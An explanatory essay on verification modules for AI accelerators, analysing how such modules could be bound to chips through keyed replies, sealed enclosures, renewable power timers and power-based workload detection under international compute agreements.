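# Preventing AI accelerators from running without, or around, an attached verification module

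## What an attached verification module is and what it has to control

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU or TPU, together with its attached memory. A verification module is a small device attached to the accelerator to check its work against agreed rules. In some designs, the module can also stop work that breaks those rules. Researchers have proposed such modules mainly for agreements between states, such as a limit on the computation used to train a single AI model.

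Suppose two rival states agree on such a ceiling. Each runs its accelerators in its own buildings and fears that the other will secretly exceed the limit. A third party could inspect both sides and tell each only whether the other complies, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with that much access. The accelerators could report on themselves, since many already have security features that would help, but then each state would depend on chips that its rival designed or could have altered. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.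 Such weaknesses would probably be harder to find in a modern accelerator than in those published algorithms, because its design is a trade secret and it has more than a hundred billion transistors.

A separate module gives both sides less to examine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that such a module can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that its designers can publish every detail without revealing anyone's commercial secrets. Inspectors could then pick finished modules at random, scan them and compare the scans with the published design. If doubts remain, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors in series, one from each bloc, with the device locking whenever their outputs differ.

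All of this makes the module trustworthy, but it doesn't stop an accelerator from running just as well after someone unplugs the module, which is the difficulty for any scheme that relies on the module for enforcement.

The idea in its present form dates from August 2024. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two requirements. First, no one should have a technically viable way to bypass the check, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable. Second, decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo outlined four layers, which were a secure processor, the inputs it needs to judge compliance, tamper detection with a self-disabling mechanism, and a power source that keeps the protection active when the machine is off. In an interim report the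 same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) presented the device as a substitute for the missing third party and described work on a prototype built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) records a grant round for the idea, with money from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson.

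ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned three fuller reports, which came out in April 2025. In their design, the module is called a guarantee processor and sits with the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The original concept, developed by David "davidad" Dalrymple, called for fully automatic enforcement, with no need for any authority to know where the chips were. In the reports, Petrie and colleagues now judge that version infeasible, at least for early devices. They treat enforcement as one configuration among several and expect early devices to need occasional physical inspection.

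### What a rack supplies to its accelerators

Petrie and Aarne use NVIDIA's NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 accelerators, as their worked example of the surrounding hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, the GB200 version holds 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays and a set of power shelves, and draws about 120 kW. Each compute tray is a flat box containing four accelerators and two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and send work to the accelerators.

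The accelerator die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to it in the same package and hold the model's weights and intermediate results. Supermicro lists up to 372 GB of this memory for each pair of accelerators in this rack. Traffic between the die and memory is heavy (about 3 terabytes per second on the older H100, according to Petrie and Aarne) and travels over connections inside the package, so a module elsewhere in the tray cannot simply be placed in its path.

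Power reaches the chip in stages. The power shelves turn the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, and a copper bus bar carries it down the back of the rack. Voltage regulators on the boards then lower it to the roughly one volt that the chip needs. A Blackwell accelerator dissipates up to 1,200 watts, which at one volt means a current of roughly a thousand amperes, so the last regulators sit close to the chip.

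The accelerator also needs firmware to start. Firmware is the low-level program that a component runs before, and underneath, any ordinary software, and it is stored in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents while the power is off. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* lists more than thirty firmware entries for a tray, with separate versions for the accelerators, the CPUs, the network cards, the programmable logic and several small security chips called roots of trust.

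A management controller oversees all these parts. It is a small computer with its own standby power supply, so it keeps running when the accelerators are off. The operator uses it over a separate network to monitor the tray, install firmware and switch the main power on and off. So the tray already contains a component that can cut the accelerators' power, but the data center's operator controls it. Petrie and Aarne note that in the NVL72 this controller sits on a plug-in card close to an industry standard, which would make it fairly easy to replace with a verification module. However, the accelerators' working data does not pass through it, and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

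That data takes two other routes. Network cards connect the tray to the rest of the data center over the scale-out network. In the later GB300 version, described in NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, each accelerator has a card that carries up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. Inside the rack, the accelerators use scale-up links called NVLink. Each accelerator has 18 of these links, one to every switch chip in the switch trays, and together they carry 1,800 gigabytes per second. This lets all 72 accelerators work as if they were one very large one. A module in the network card's position could therefore monitor traffic between racks and still miss everything the 72 accelerators send one another.

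The newest generation keeps this layout. NVIDIA reported in July 2026 that its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks were running at several cloud companies, and Tom's Hardware lists the same kinds of components: accelerator with stacked memory, CPU, scale-up switch and network card. However, the new compute tray has no internal cables, fans or hoses, so it probably has fewer places where an outsider could attach a part.

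Power, code and data thus all reach the accelerator through equipment that the operator owns, maintains and can replace.

### Signatures, keys and attestation

Most proposals for tying a module to an accelerator draw on a handful of cryptographic tools.

A *public-key signature* uses two matching numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible in practice.

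*Secure boot* applies this to firmware. The manufacturer fixes a public key, or a fingerprint of one, in the chip. Each time the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and stops if the check fails. Many devices add rollback protection, which blocks older versions even when their signatures are valid. Secure boot protects a verification scheme by keeping the operator from loading altered firmware, but it also keeps a treaty body from adding a check for the module unless the manufacturer signs the change. It establishes only who approved the firmware, so a suspicious state will also ask whether the firmware does what the approver claims.

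*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it runs. The device signs with a private key that, if the design works as intended, never leaves it. A recording of an old attestation would also carry a valid signature, so the verifier (the party that wants proof of how the accelerators are used) first sends a *nonce*, a number used only once, which the device must include in what it signs. An old recording fails this check because it was made before the verifier chose the nonce. A module's attestation describes only the module, so it does not show that the accelerator beside it is the right one, or that the accelerator is connected at all.

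Public-key operations are too slow for bulk data, so two devices use them once to share a *symmetric session key*, a random secret that both encrypts and decrypts the data they exchange afterward. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each guarantee processor generates a session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the devices allowed to read the data, and sends it to them. A device that never receives the key can't read the data.

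Commercial accelerators already combine several of these tools under the name confidential computing, which shields a customer's data from the machine's owner. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA's early-access version still covered only a single server node. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* lists rack-wide protection among the new platform's features.

### Reporting, visible removal and dependence

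People who propose verification modules want different things from them, and the hardware requirements differ a good deal.

The least demanding aim is reporting. The prover, who operates the accelerators, wants to show what they have been doing, and the module signs records of it. Petrie and colleagues describe how such records could also support a claim that no forbidden training run took place. If the signed workloads account for a data center's full capacity, and none of them belongs to such a run, no capacity was left for one. The module doesn't need to control the accelerator for this to work, because an operator who unplugs the module leaves a gap in the records and has to explain it. However, the verifier must know how many accelerators exist, and the module's measurements must be accurate. Software running on confidential-computing hardware can serve the same purpose, but as Petrie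 and Aarne point out, it makes records hard to fake without preventing anyone from running different software.

A second aim is to make removal visible. A tamper-evident seal or enclosure surrounds the module and accelerator, so that anyone who separates them leaves traces for an inspector to find. How secure each seal must be depends partly on how many an attacker would have to defeat. An expert may well defeat one without leaving a trace, but doing so on a large fraction of the accelerators in a data center, with cameras running, would be much harder. The weakness is delay, because the verifier learns of the removal only at the next inspection or when an expected signal fails to arrive, and the accelerator may have been running without the module until then.

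The most demanding aim is dependence, which means making the accelerator useless without its module. Engineers would say that the module gates the accelerator, which operates only while the module continues to authorise it. The 2024 memo called for an extreme form of this, in which tampering causes permanent destruction. A milder form uses licences, which are signed permissions that expire after a set time or amount of work, so an accelerator cut off from its module stops when its last licence expires. Either form has to work in the prover's own building, against people with tools, time and unrestricted access, possibly with no inspector present.

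A module can meet one of these aims but not the next. For instance, one existing flexHEG prototype measures the accelerator's power consumption at high resolution. This provides useful evidence of what the chip is doing, but measurement alone does not let the module control the chip.

### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong a scheme must be depends on who might cheat and whether they mind being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne give Volkswagen as a corporate example of covert cheating, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

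In treaty verification, the cheating state is covert by definition, since a state that had openly left the treaty would have no reason to fool the verifier. It could still assign hundreds of specialists to the task, and if it helped design the equipment, it could have left in a subtle flaw, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one kind of laser attack. But it has to hide all this from random inspections, foreign intelligence services and its own potential whistleblowers. Keeping good records and making any removal of the module visible may therefore be enough against this adversary.

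Treaty enforcement is harder, because the state may announce that it is leaving, expel the inspectors and put thousands of experts to work in the open. It then no longer has to worry about breaking seals. Once its engineers have a method that works on one accelerator, they can turn it into a routine for the rest, so the time and money needed for each further accelerator matter most. A state that wants its computing capacity back has to free thousands or millions of accelerators, while a thief who wants a model's weights may need to compromise only one. Petrie and Aarne therefore do not require perfect security, only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors.

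A module that can stop an accelerator also threatens the accelerator's owner, because anyone who has hidden a backdoor in the module could use it for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. No state will accept a module that it suspects a rival can use to stop its accelerators at will. This is one reason Petrie and colleagues want to keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no remote command can trigger it.

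Verification alone might be enough to sustain an agreement, without making accelerators depend on the module to run. In a simple game-theoretic model by the same authors, an agreement can hold if detection is fast enough to keep a defector's chance of winning the AI race at 75 percent or less. Participants must also put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10 percent or more, and consider winning no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. Making accelerators depend on the module would not bind a chip-making state forever, since it could start producing accelerators without modules. But it can deny a departing state the immediate use of the accelerators it already has, which matters most when that stock is large compared with what the state could build in a year or two. Whether the stock becomes unusable depends on what an accelerator does in the minutes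 after someone removes its module.

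## Why a module outside the chip cannot gate an unmodified accelerator

An unmodified accelerator is one whose silicon and firmware contain nothing that checks for a verification module. It keeps running after someone unplugs the module, for the following reason:

1. An accelerator responds only to what reaches its connections: power, a clock signal that paces its circuits, a reset signal that restarts it, firmware and data.
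2. An unmodified accelerator does not check who supplies these things.
3. Whoever holds the accelerator can supply them from another source.
4. Therefore the holder can remove or replace the module, and the accelerator will still run.

An accelerator's next state is *f*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is its current internal state, *x* is the signals arriving at its connections, and *f* is a function determined by its circuits and firmware. The result does not depend on where *x* came from, so two sources that deliver the same *x* produce the same behaviour. A module can gate the accelerator only if *f* requires some input that only the module can produce, and an unmodified accelerator requires no such input.

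### Testing the premises

The claim that an accelerator responds only to its connections holds up well, even against a module designed to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would discharge into an accelerator when someone tampers with its enclosure. This needs no cooperation from the chip, but the surge still travels through a connection. The threat therefore depends on sensors detecting the attacker early enough for the surge to arrive before the attacker cuts that connection.

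Secure boot rejects unsigned firmware, so it is too strong to say that an unmodified accelerator doesn't check its suppliers. However, a signature stays valid whoever delivers the file, so an operator can load an identical copy from any source. The argument requires only the narrower claim that nothing the accelerator checks depends on a secret held by the module, which is true of every unmodified accelerator by definition.

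The most disputable point is whether the holder can really supply everything from elsewhere. Some evidence from practice suggests that it can. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Factories were apparently already taking accelerator hardware apart and reassembling it in another form. Amazon also fits its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, according to Petrie and Aarne.

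A designer might have the module supply something too hard for the prover to reproduce, such as bandwidth, but this would be an obstacle only if nobody could obtain an equally fast part without a module in it. Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass, and they suggest building it into the network card. Few organisations could design a card that handles 100 gigabytes per second, and a scale-up switch would be harder still, but the prover can use the ordinary card that the module displaced.

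Memory comes closest to meeting that condition. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the module's logic into future high-bandwidth memory, partly because such memory is difficult to manufacture and every leading accelerator needs it. An attacker would have to obtain equivalent memory and rebuild the package around the die. That could be a serious obstacle, but the memory is part of the accelerator and its manufacturer would have to change it, so this would not be a module outside an unmodified accelerator.

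The other candidate is secret information that the accelerator can't work without, such as firmware or tuned electrical settings. Nobody can buy this from another supplier, but it stays the same each time the accelerator starts, so anyone who copies it once no longer needs the module. A single leak of shared firmware would let every accelerator that uses it run without the module. Settings specific to one chip would be safer, but the holder could recreate them after obtaining the tuning procedure. A lasting gate needs a reply that changes every time and that only the module can compute.

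The argument also assumes that the owner's engineers can reach the accelerator's connections. If a sealed enclosure keeps them out, they cannot substitute another source for the module, and the argument fails for as long as the seal holds. If they can reach the connections but know that an inspector would notice the substitution, the accelerator would still run without its module, but a state that wants to avoid detection would have a reason to leave the module in place.

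### Three ways out

A designer who wants the accelerator to depend on its module can therefore do one of three things.

The only remedy that changes the accelerator itself is to make it require a *keyed reply* from the module. The accelerator generates a nonce and sends it to the module, which computes a reply using a secret key. The accelerator checks the reply and continues only if it is correct. Recorded replies and replies from a substitute module that lacks the key both fail this check.

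A *physical boundary* can enclose the accelerator and module together, so that nobody can reach the connections between them without breaking in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes locked servers in which separate devices detect forbidden work and the enclosure, rather than the chip, protects against tampering. Such an enclosure could surround one accelerator, a rack or, in an extreme case that Petrie and Aarne mention, an entire data center.

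Inspection, using seals, cameras and visits, can reveal that the module has been separated from the accelerator. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says tamper evidence may be enough where someone can occasionally examine the hardware. Inspection works only if the owner cares about the result.

These differ most when the adversary is overt. Suppose a state has left the agreement and expelled the inspectors, and its engineers have opened the enclosures without triggering any mechanism that would destroy the accelerators. They now have working accelerators on a bench, with the modules beside them. Inspection no longer restrains this state, because it doesn't care whether violations are detected. The boundary only kept people away from the connections, so now that it has been breached, the original argument applies again, and an unmodified accelerator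 will run on ordinary power, firmware and data.

An accelerator that requires a keyed reply is unchanged after the engineers open the box. It sends its nonce, receives no valid reply and stops.

The engineers still have the module, however, and it contains the secret key. If they can extract the key, they can build a substitute. Otherwise, they might leave the module connected and feed it false readings so that it keeps approving forbidden work. The module must therefore protect or erase its key under attack, and its authority to approve work should expire unless the parties to the agreement renew it. Each accelerator also needs a different key, or one extracted key would work for all of them.

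With those precautions, the departing state has to attack accelerators or modules one at a time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges it economically implausible even for highly capable actors to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, but does not measure the cost. Ansari worries more that a state could plant a flaw during design or manufacture, which would then be present in an entire production run. The case for enclosures is weaker, because Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current ones and find it difficult to estimate what each further device would cost the attacker.

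### How much the accelerator has to cooperate

Accelerator-side cooperation means any feature of the chip or its firmware that prevents the chip from working without the module. The degree of cooperation can vary, but any amount requires the consent of both the accelerator's manufacturer and its operator.

| Cooperation | What ties the accelerator to the module | Who must consent | What could undo the tie |
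|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing in the accelerator | The operator, who allows the module into the machine | Unplugging the module |
| Existing security features, enabled by new signed firmware | Firmware that stops work without a valid reply | The accelerator's manufacturer as well, since it must write and sign the firmware | An attack on the start-up check, or later signed firmware that omits the requirement |
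| New circuits on the die | Circuits that withhold essential functions without a valid reply | The manufacturer again, years in advance and for each type of accelerator | Altering chips one by one, stealing keys, or a flaw planted before production |

Some accelerators may already support the firmware option. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed making accelerators stop unless they have an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support this within a year if they had verified firmware, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Based on public documents, NVIDIA's H100 appeared to have all three. A similar check could accept a reply from a module in the same machine. Rollback protection is essential because the operator could otherwise reinstall the previous firmware.

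NVIDIA's chips also seem to have processors that could run such a check. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each of its accelerators contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which form a management processor with access to everything on the chip.

The weakness of this option is that whoever can sign firmware can also sign a version without the check. If an agreement between the United States and China relied on NVIDIA firmware, the US government could try to compel NVIDIA to free US accelerators from the check, while China could not do the same. NVIDIA could also sign firmware that stopped Chinese accelerators. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only when a set number of named parties have signed it. To remove the imbalance, the accelerator's own start-up check would have to follow the same rule, which probably requires new silicon if the chip's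 start-up code is fixed in read-only memory.

Firmware for another component might be easier to obtain, since several companies supply the parts around an accelerator, but the operator could replace that component. If the maker of a network card made the card work only with the module attached, for example, the operator could install a different card.

New circuits on the die would not depend on replaceable parts in this way, but they would require far more work from the manufacturer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of security blocks on each chip, each of which would separately check for current authorisation. The manufacturer would have to put more effort into design and might have to delay a commercial product. CNAS suggests that the US government persuade chip firms by making commitments about future access to export markets. It adds that few countries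 would need to coordinate, because the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a small group of allies. This reasoning suits export controls, where the seller's side sets the terms. An agreement that also covered accelerators designed by Huawei would need consent in China, and each side would have to satisfy itself that the other's new circuits had no functions beyond those in the design.

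### A module in a spare expansion slot

A module plugged into an expansion slot would depend heavily on the accelerator. These slots use PCIe, a standard connection for cards and drives. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVL72 tray has eight PCIe slots for drives, some of which may be empty. NVIDIA supports direct memory access by other companies' devices, so a device can read the accelerator's memory without going through the main processor. A module in one of these slots could perhaps sample the memory and compare the samples with the operator's declared work.

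Without cooperation from the accelerator, the module can gather evidence but can't gate anything. The tray worked when the slot was empty, and it will work again when the operator removes the card. If the module could also write to memory, it might crash a forbidden job, but only while it stayed plugged in. Its readings pass through several other components first, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to falsify the readings. The module also conflicts with confidential computing, which, as implemented at the time, blocked outside devices from reading the memory.

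Sealing the tray would stop the operator from pulling out the card. It might also protect the readings, provided every component they pass through was inside the seal. Once someone got inside, though, they could remove the card as they could from any ordinary slot.

Now suppose that NVIDIA signs firmware that makes the accelerator send a nonce to the module every hour and stop if it doesn't receive a valid reply. With the same card, slot and wiring, removing the card now stops the accelerator within an hour. The card no longer needs to be in that slot for the gate to work, because the accelerator checks the reply's content and not its origin. The module's position still affects what data it can observe. O'Gara and colleagues make the related point that the output of a small cryptographic processor can't be trusted if its input was false. An operator who can give the module false information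 about the contents of memory doesn't need to break the gate, since the module will keep sending valid replies.

Moving the check from firmware into circuits on the die would remove the risk of someone replacing the firmware, but the card would still supply the replies and could still receive false readings. Fixing that would require a better way to observe the accelerator's work, for instance from inside the chip or from an interlock on its data path.

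So accelerator-side cooperation solves the problem of removal but not the problem of observation. A designer can solve the two separately, keeping the check on the accelerator very simple and leaving the complicated work of judging compliance to a module that both sides can inspect.

### Retrofitted or integrated hardware

The main proposals agree that integrated hardware would be harder to separate from the accelerator, but they draw different conclusions about what to build.

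Petrie and Aarne expect integration into the chip or its circuit board to give the best security and access to data. Signals that stay inside a chip are much harder to alter. Integration also makes it harder to divert accelerators from the supply chain before their modules are fitted, because the same manufacturing step produces both. They say an attacker may find retrofitted hardware easier to decouple from the accelerator, and they propose a retrofitted enclosure to address this. However, deep integration makes mutual trust harder, because outsiders would find it harder to audit a mechanism spread throughout a proprietary chip. They suggest confining the mechanism to dedicated blocks whose design the manufacturer could publish.

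In their analysis, the time integration would take is a strong argument against it. They estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older accelerators stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the transition would have finished between about the end of 2028 and early 2033, well after their target of 2027. The second estimate assumes that the world's stock of accelerators keeps growing quickly, and if growth slows, the older ones will matter for longer.

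Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend that outside developers build a retrofit, with an interlock in the network card and a tamper-evident enclosure. They think it could be deployed in two to four years if it is easy to integrate with current hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly estimates one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. The retrofit that Petrie and Aarne recommend for speed would help to verify an agreement, but it would do little to constrain a state that had openly left the agreement, because its enclosure only reveals tampering and does not prevent it.

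CNAS's example design builds a hardened security module into every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module blocks the chip from operating unless the firmware and, where required, the licence are up to date. The work would start with firmware updates for exported chips, then add tamper evidence, and eventually provide protection strong enough to make inspections less necessary. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari reports that the CNAS team allows a further four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread.

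Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility but doesn't directly rank retrofitted against integrated hardware. It places both the enclosed guarantee processor and the off-switches built into the die in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some flexHEG prototypes exist, but they measure power or demonstrate parts of the idea, and Ansari objects that nobody has built either full design and tested it against physical attack. For international verification, Ansari prefers the enclosed processor. It lets designers concentrate their defences in one hardened perimeter instead of protecting thousands of small, exposed blocks across the chip, but it also creates a single point of failure.

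*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the strongest reasons to distrust the integrated approach. Makers of high-performance chips have a mixed security record and strong incentives to put speed first, and they usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to the survey, on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable flaws without a major effort, especially if they are complex. This is a good reason to keep compliance checking off the accelerator. It applies less to a small circuit or piece of firmware that only verifies a reply, although such a check could still contain a fatal mistake.

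None of these proposals lets an outside module control an unmodified accelerator without relying on a boundary. New circuits can't be added to accelerators already in use, so the remaining options are firmware signed by the manufacturer or an enclosure around the machine. O'Gara and colleagues consider methods that can be retrofitted especially valuable because manufacturers keep adding to the stock of unmodified accelerators.

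## Switching the accelerator's power from the module

Cutting the power is the most obvious way for a module to stop an accelerator, and it needs no help from the chip's designer. But the module has to control a point on the power path that the operator can't easily wire around.

### From the rack's supply to the die

Converters in each NVL72 compute tray often lower the voltage from the 50-volt bus bar to an intermediate level, such as 12 volts, before the last regulators beside the chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) put the supply voltage of modern accelerators near 1 volt and estimate that it varies by roughly 10 percent either way as a chip changes speed.

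Suppose the die runs at 0.8 volts. Current is power divided by voltage, so a 1,200-watt chip takes

1,200 W ÷ 0.8 V = 1,500 A.

The estimate of 1,500 A is slightly high, because the memory in the package has its own supplies. A switch wastes power in proportion to the square of the current through it. At 1,500 A, a switch with a resistance of 0.1 milliohms would dissipate 225 watts as heat and drop 0.15 volts, almost a fifth of the die's supply voltage. On the 50-volt side, the same switch would carry 24 A and waste about 0.06 watts. A small module therefore can't carry the current delivered to the die, and has to control either an upstream switch or the regulator.

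| Point of interruption | Current there at full load | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rack bus bar, 50 V | About 2,400 A for a 120 kW rack, of which the 72 accelerators take 1,728 A (86.4 kW) | The whole rack |
| Tray input, 50 V | 96 A for four accelerators, plus the rest of the tray | Four accelerators and their CPUs |
| One accelerator's feed, 50 V | 24 A | One accelerator |
| Enable signal of the last regulator | A tiny control current | One accelerator |
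| Regulator inside the package | 100 A entering the package, if it enters at 12 V | One accelerator |

These currents leave out conversion losses.

Switching power at the rack shuts down all 72 accelerators, even if only one of them triggered the shutdown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) goes further and treats shutting down a whole facility from a single point as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubts. That works while inspectors or a cooperative operator control the switch, but not once a state has expelled the inspectors and controls it itself.

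A tray-level switch also cuts power to the CPUs, which could otherwise have saved the accelerators' work. A module could instead use the enable signal to turn off only the accelerators' voltage regulators. Regulators of this kind usually have a low-current input that turns them on or off, so the module could control 1,500 A through one thin wire.

Plug-in accelerators draw power from both the slot and separate cables, so Leiden University's Accelerated Computing research group had to modify the riser cards in a computing cluster to measure the accelerators' power use. A module that controlled only the cables would leave the slot supply on.

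### A timer that needs renewing

A module that cuts power only when it receives an order is easy to defeat, since the operator can block the order. It's safer to make power depend on regular renewals:

1. The regulator stays off unless the module actively drives the enable signal, so a dead or missing module leaves the accelerator off.
2. The module sends out a nonce and its own identity. The body that authorises operation returns a signed consent containing both, with a duration.
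3. The module checks the signature and restarts a countdown.
4. Shortly before the countdown ends, the module warns the tray's CPUs so that they can save the job.
5. At zero, the module releases the enable signal. A module that has lost power also restarts at zero, so switching it off gains no time.

If consent lasts 24 hours and the module requests a new one every hour, it can miss 23 renewals in a row without the consent lapsing. However, forbidden work could continue for up to a day after the authority stops signing. Petrie and Aarne describe the same trade-off for licences: a device with a three-month licence could run for that long without following a new rule. They suggest delivering frequent licences through data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, so that nothing can leak out of the data center. But a one-way link can't carry the module's nonce out, so the module would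 have to check freshness using serial numbers and its own clock.

With only two parties, if either state's signature is enough, each will keep renewing its own accelerators, and if both must sign, each can shut down the other's accelerators by not signing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With a timer, an accelerator stops unless it is renewed, so the rule has to require several parties to refuse renewal. For example, if any three of five signatories can renew, it takes three refusals to stop an accelerator.

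A mistaken power cut wastes a lot of computing time because large training runs are synchronous. As Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains, the accelerators repeatedly compute and then wait for the slowest one, so losing one stalls the rest. The accelerator that loses power also loses the contents of its memory, and the job usually has to return to its last saved checkpoint. If a run on 16,000 accelerators saves every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, an unannounced cut loses an average of 15 minutes of work plus the restart time on every accelerator, or about 6,700 accelerator-hours in total.

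Training runs already survive many failures. Petrie and Aarne cite the training of Meta's Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, about once every 2.8 hours. If each accelerator had a module that cut its power by mistake once a year, the modules would have added nearly 2,400 interruptions, five times as many as Meta had from all causes. To add less than 5 percent to Meta's total, each module could cut power by mistake no more than about once a century. These figures assume that modules fail independently. An outage at the signing authority that outlasted the consent period would stop every accelerator at once, although step 4 would give the operator time to save the work.

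### How strong the gate is

A power switch can't distinguish permitted workloads from forbidden ones, so that check has to happen elsewhere. Limiting the power instead of cutting it wouldn't help much, because the same power limit could allow very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, depending mostly on the number format.

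An unmodified chip also runs on any adequate power supply. Building one that delivers a steady 1,500 A beside the die would take real engineering, but the operator already owns a board that does this. The enable signal is convenient for the module to control because it is a simple on-off signal with low current, but this also makes it easy to replace. If the module controls nothing else, the operator can supply that signal and leave the high-current circuitry alone.

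A voltage regulator that accepted only authenticated commands from its own module would be better. To bypass the module, the operator would then have to replace the regulator, which means reworking the board for each accelerator. That would slow down a state trying to bypass the modules on thousands of accelerators, but it wouldn't stop the state from doing so.

Putting the regulator, module and accelerator inside one sealed boundary leaves no exposed wire. The operator supplies 50 volts from outside and can turn the accelerator off, but can't turn it on without the module. The boundary then has to let out more heat, about 133 watts for each 1,200-watt chip, assuming the regulators are 90 percent efficient. This gate works only until someone breaks the seal, unless opening the enclosure also destroys the chip.

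The last regulator could instead go inside the accelerator package. If it checked a keyed reply, an outside supply would no longer be enough, and an attacker would have to rebuild the package around the die or alter the regulator. This is probably the strongest form of power gate, but the accelerator's manufacturer has to build it, so it can't be retrofitted. Moving the regulator inside gains very little if the package exposes an ordinary enable pin instead of requiring a keyed reply.

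### Measuring power from the same position

A module on the power path can measure the current as well as interrupt it. One flexHEG prototype records power at high resolution but does not interrupt it. Petrie and Aarne value such readings because they are hard to falsify without physical changes and can be compared with other records. Some production machines already have the sensors. *HPC HW POWER MONITORING* describes Atos supercomputers that sample each blade's power 1,000 times a second and its voltage regulators 100 times a second. But those readings go through the management controller, which the operator runs.

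It matters who controls the power readings, because an operator who owns the hardware could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the accelerators' own sensors, including power sensors, to separate training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine GPU types. Their method assumes that some further mechanism prevents false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stands out mainly because the power draw drops briefly when it updates the model's weights.

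Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier still detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which mixed inference with small updates to a few added weights, it detected between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised detection to at least 98 percent.

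A verifier with a list of declared workloads can check only whether the accelerator is doing anything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, made with a similar probe on one H200. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

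That result would be good for an inspector, but it's far too many false alarms for an automatic power switch. At the same rate, 16,000 accelerators would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. The rate is based on a single alarm, and the accelerator was idle for most of the test, so the true rate could be very different. Kimpson treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, much as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly. An alarm shows only that the accelerator did something undeclared, which could be harmless non-AI work.

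The detector can also miss training without showing any sign of failure. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the calibration recordings exceeded it. Adding 18 segments of training to the 340 calibration segments raised the threshold enough to hide one training run completely, and it caused no extra alarms. A verifier therefore has to supervise the calibration recordings and test the detector with known training that closely resembles the declared work. The experiment used one small model and did not test disguises adapted to the detector.

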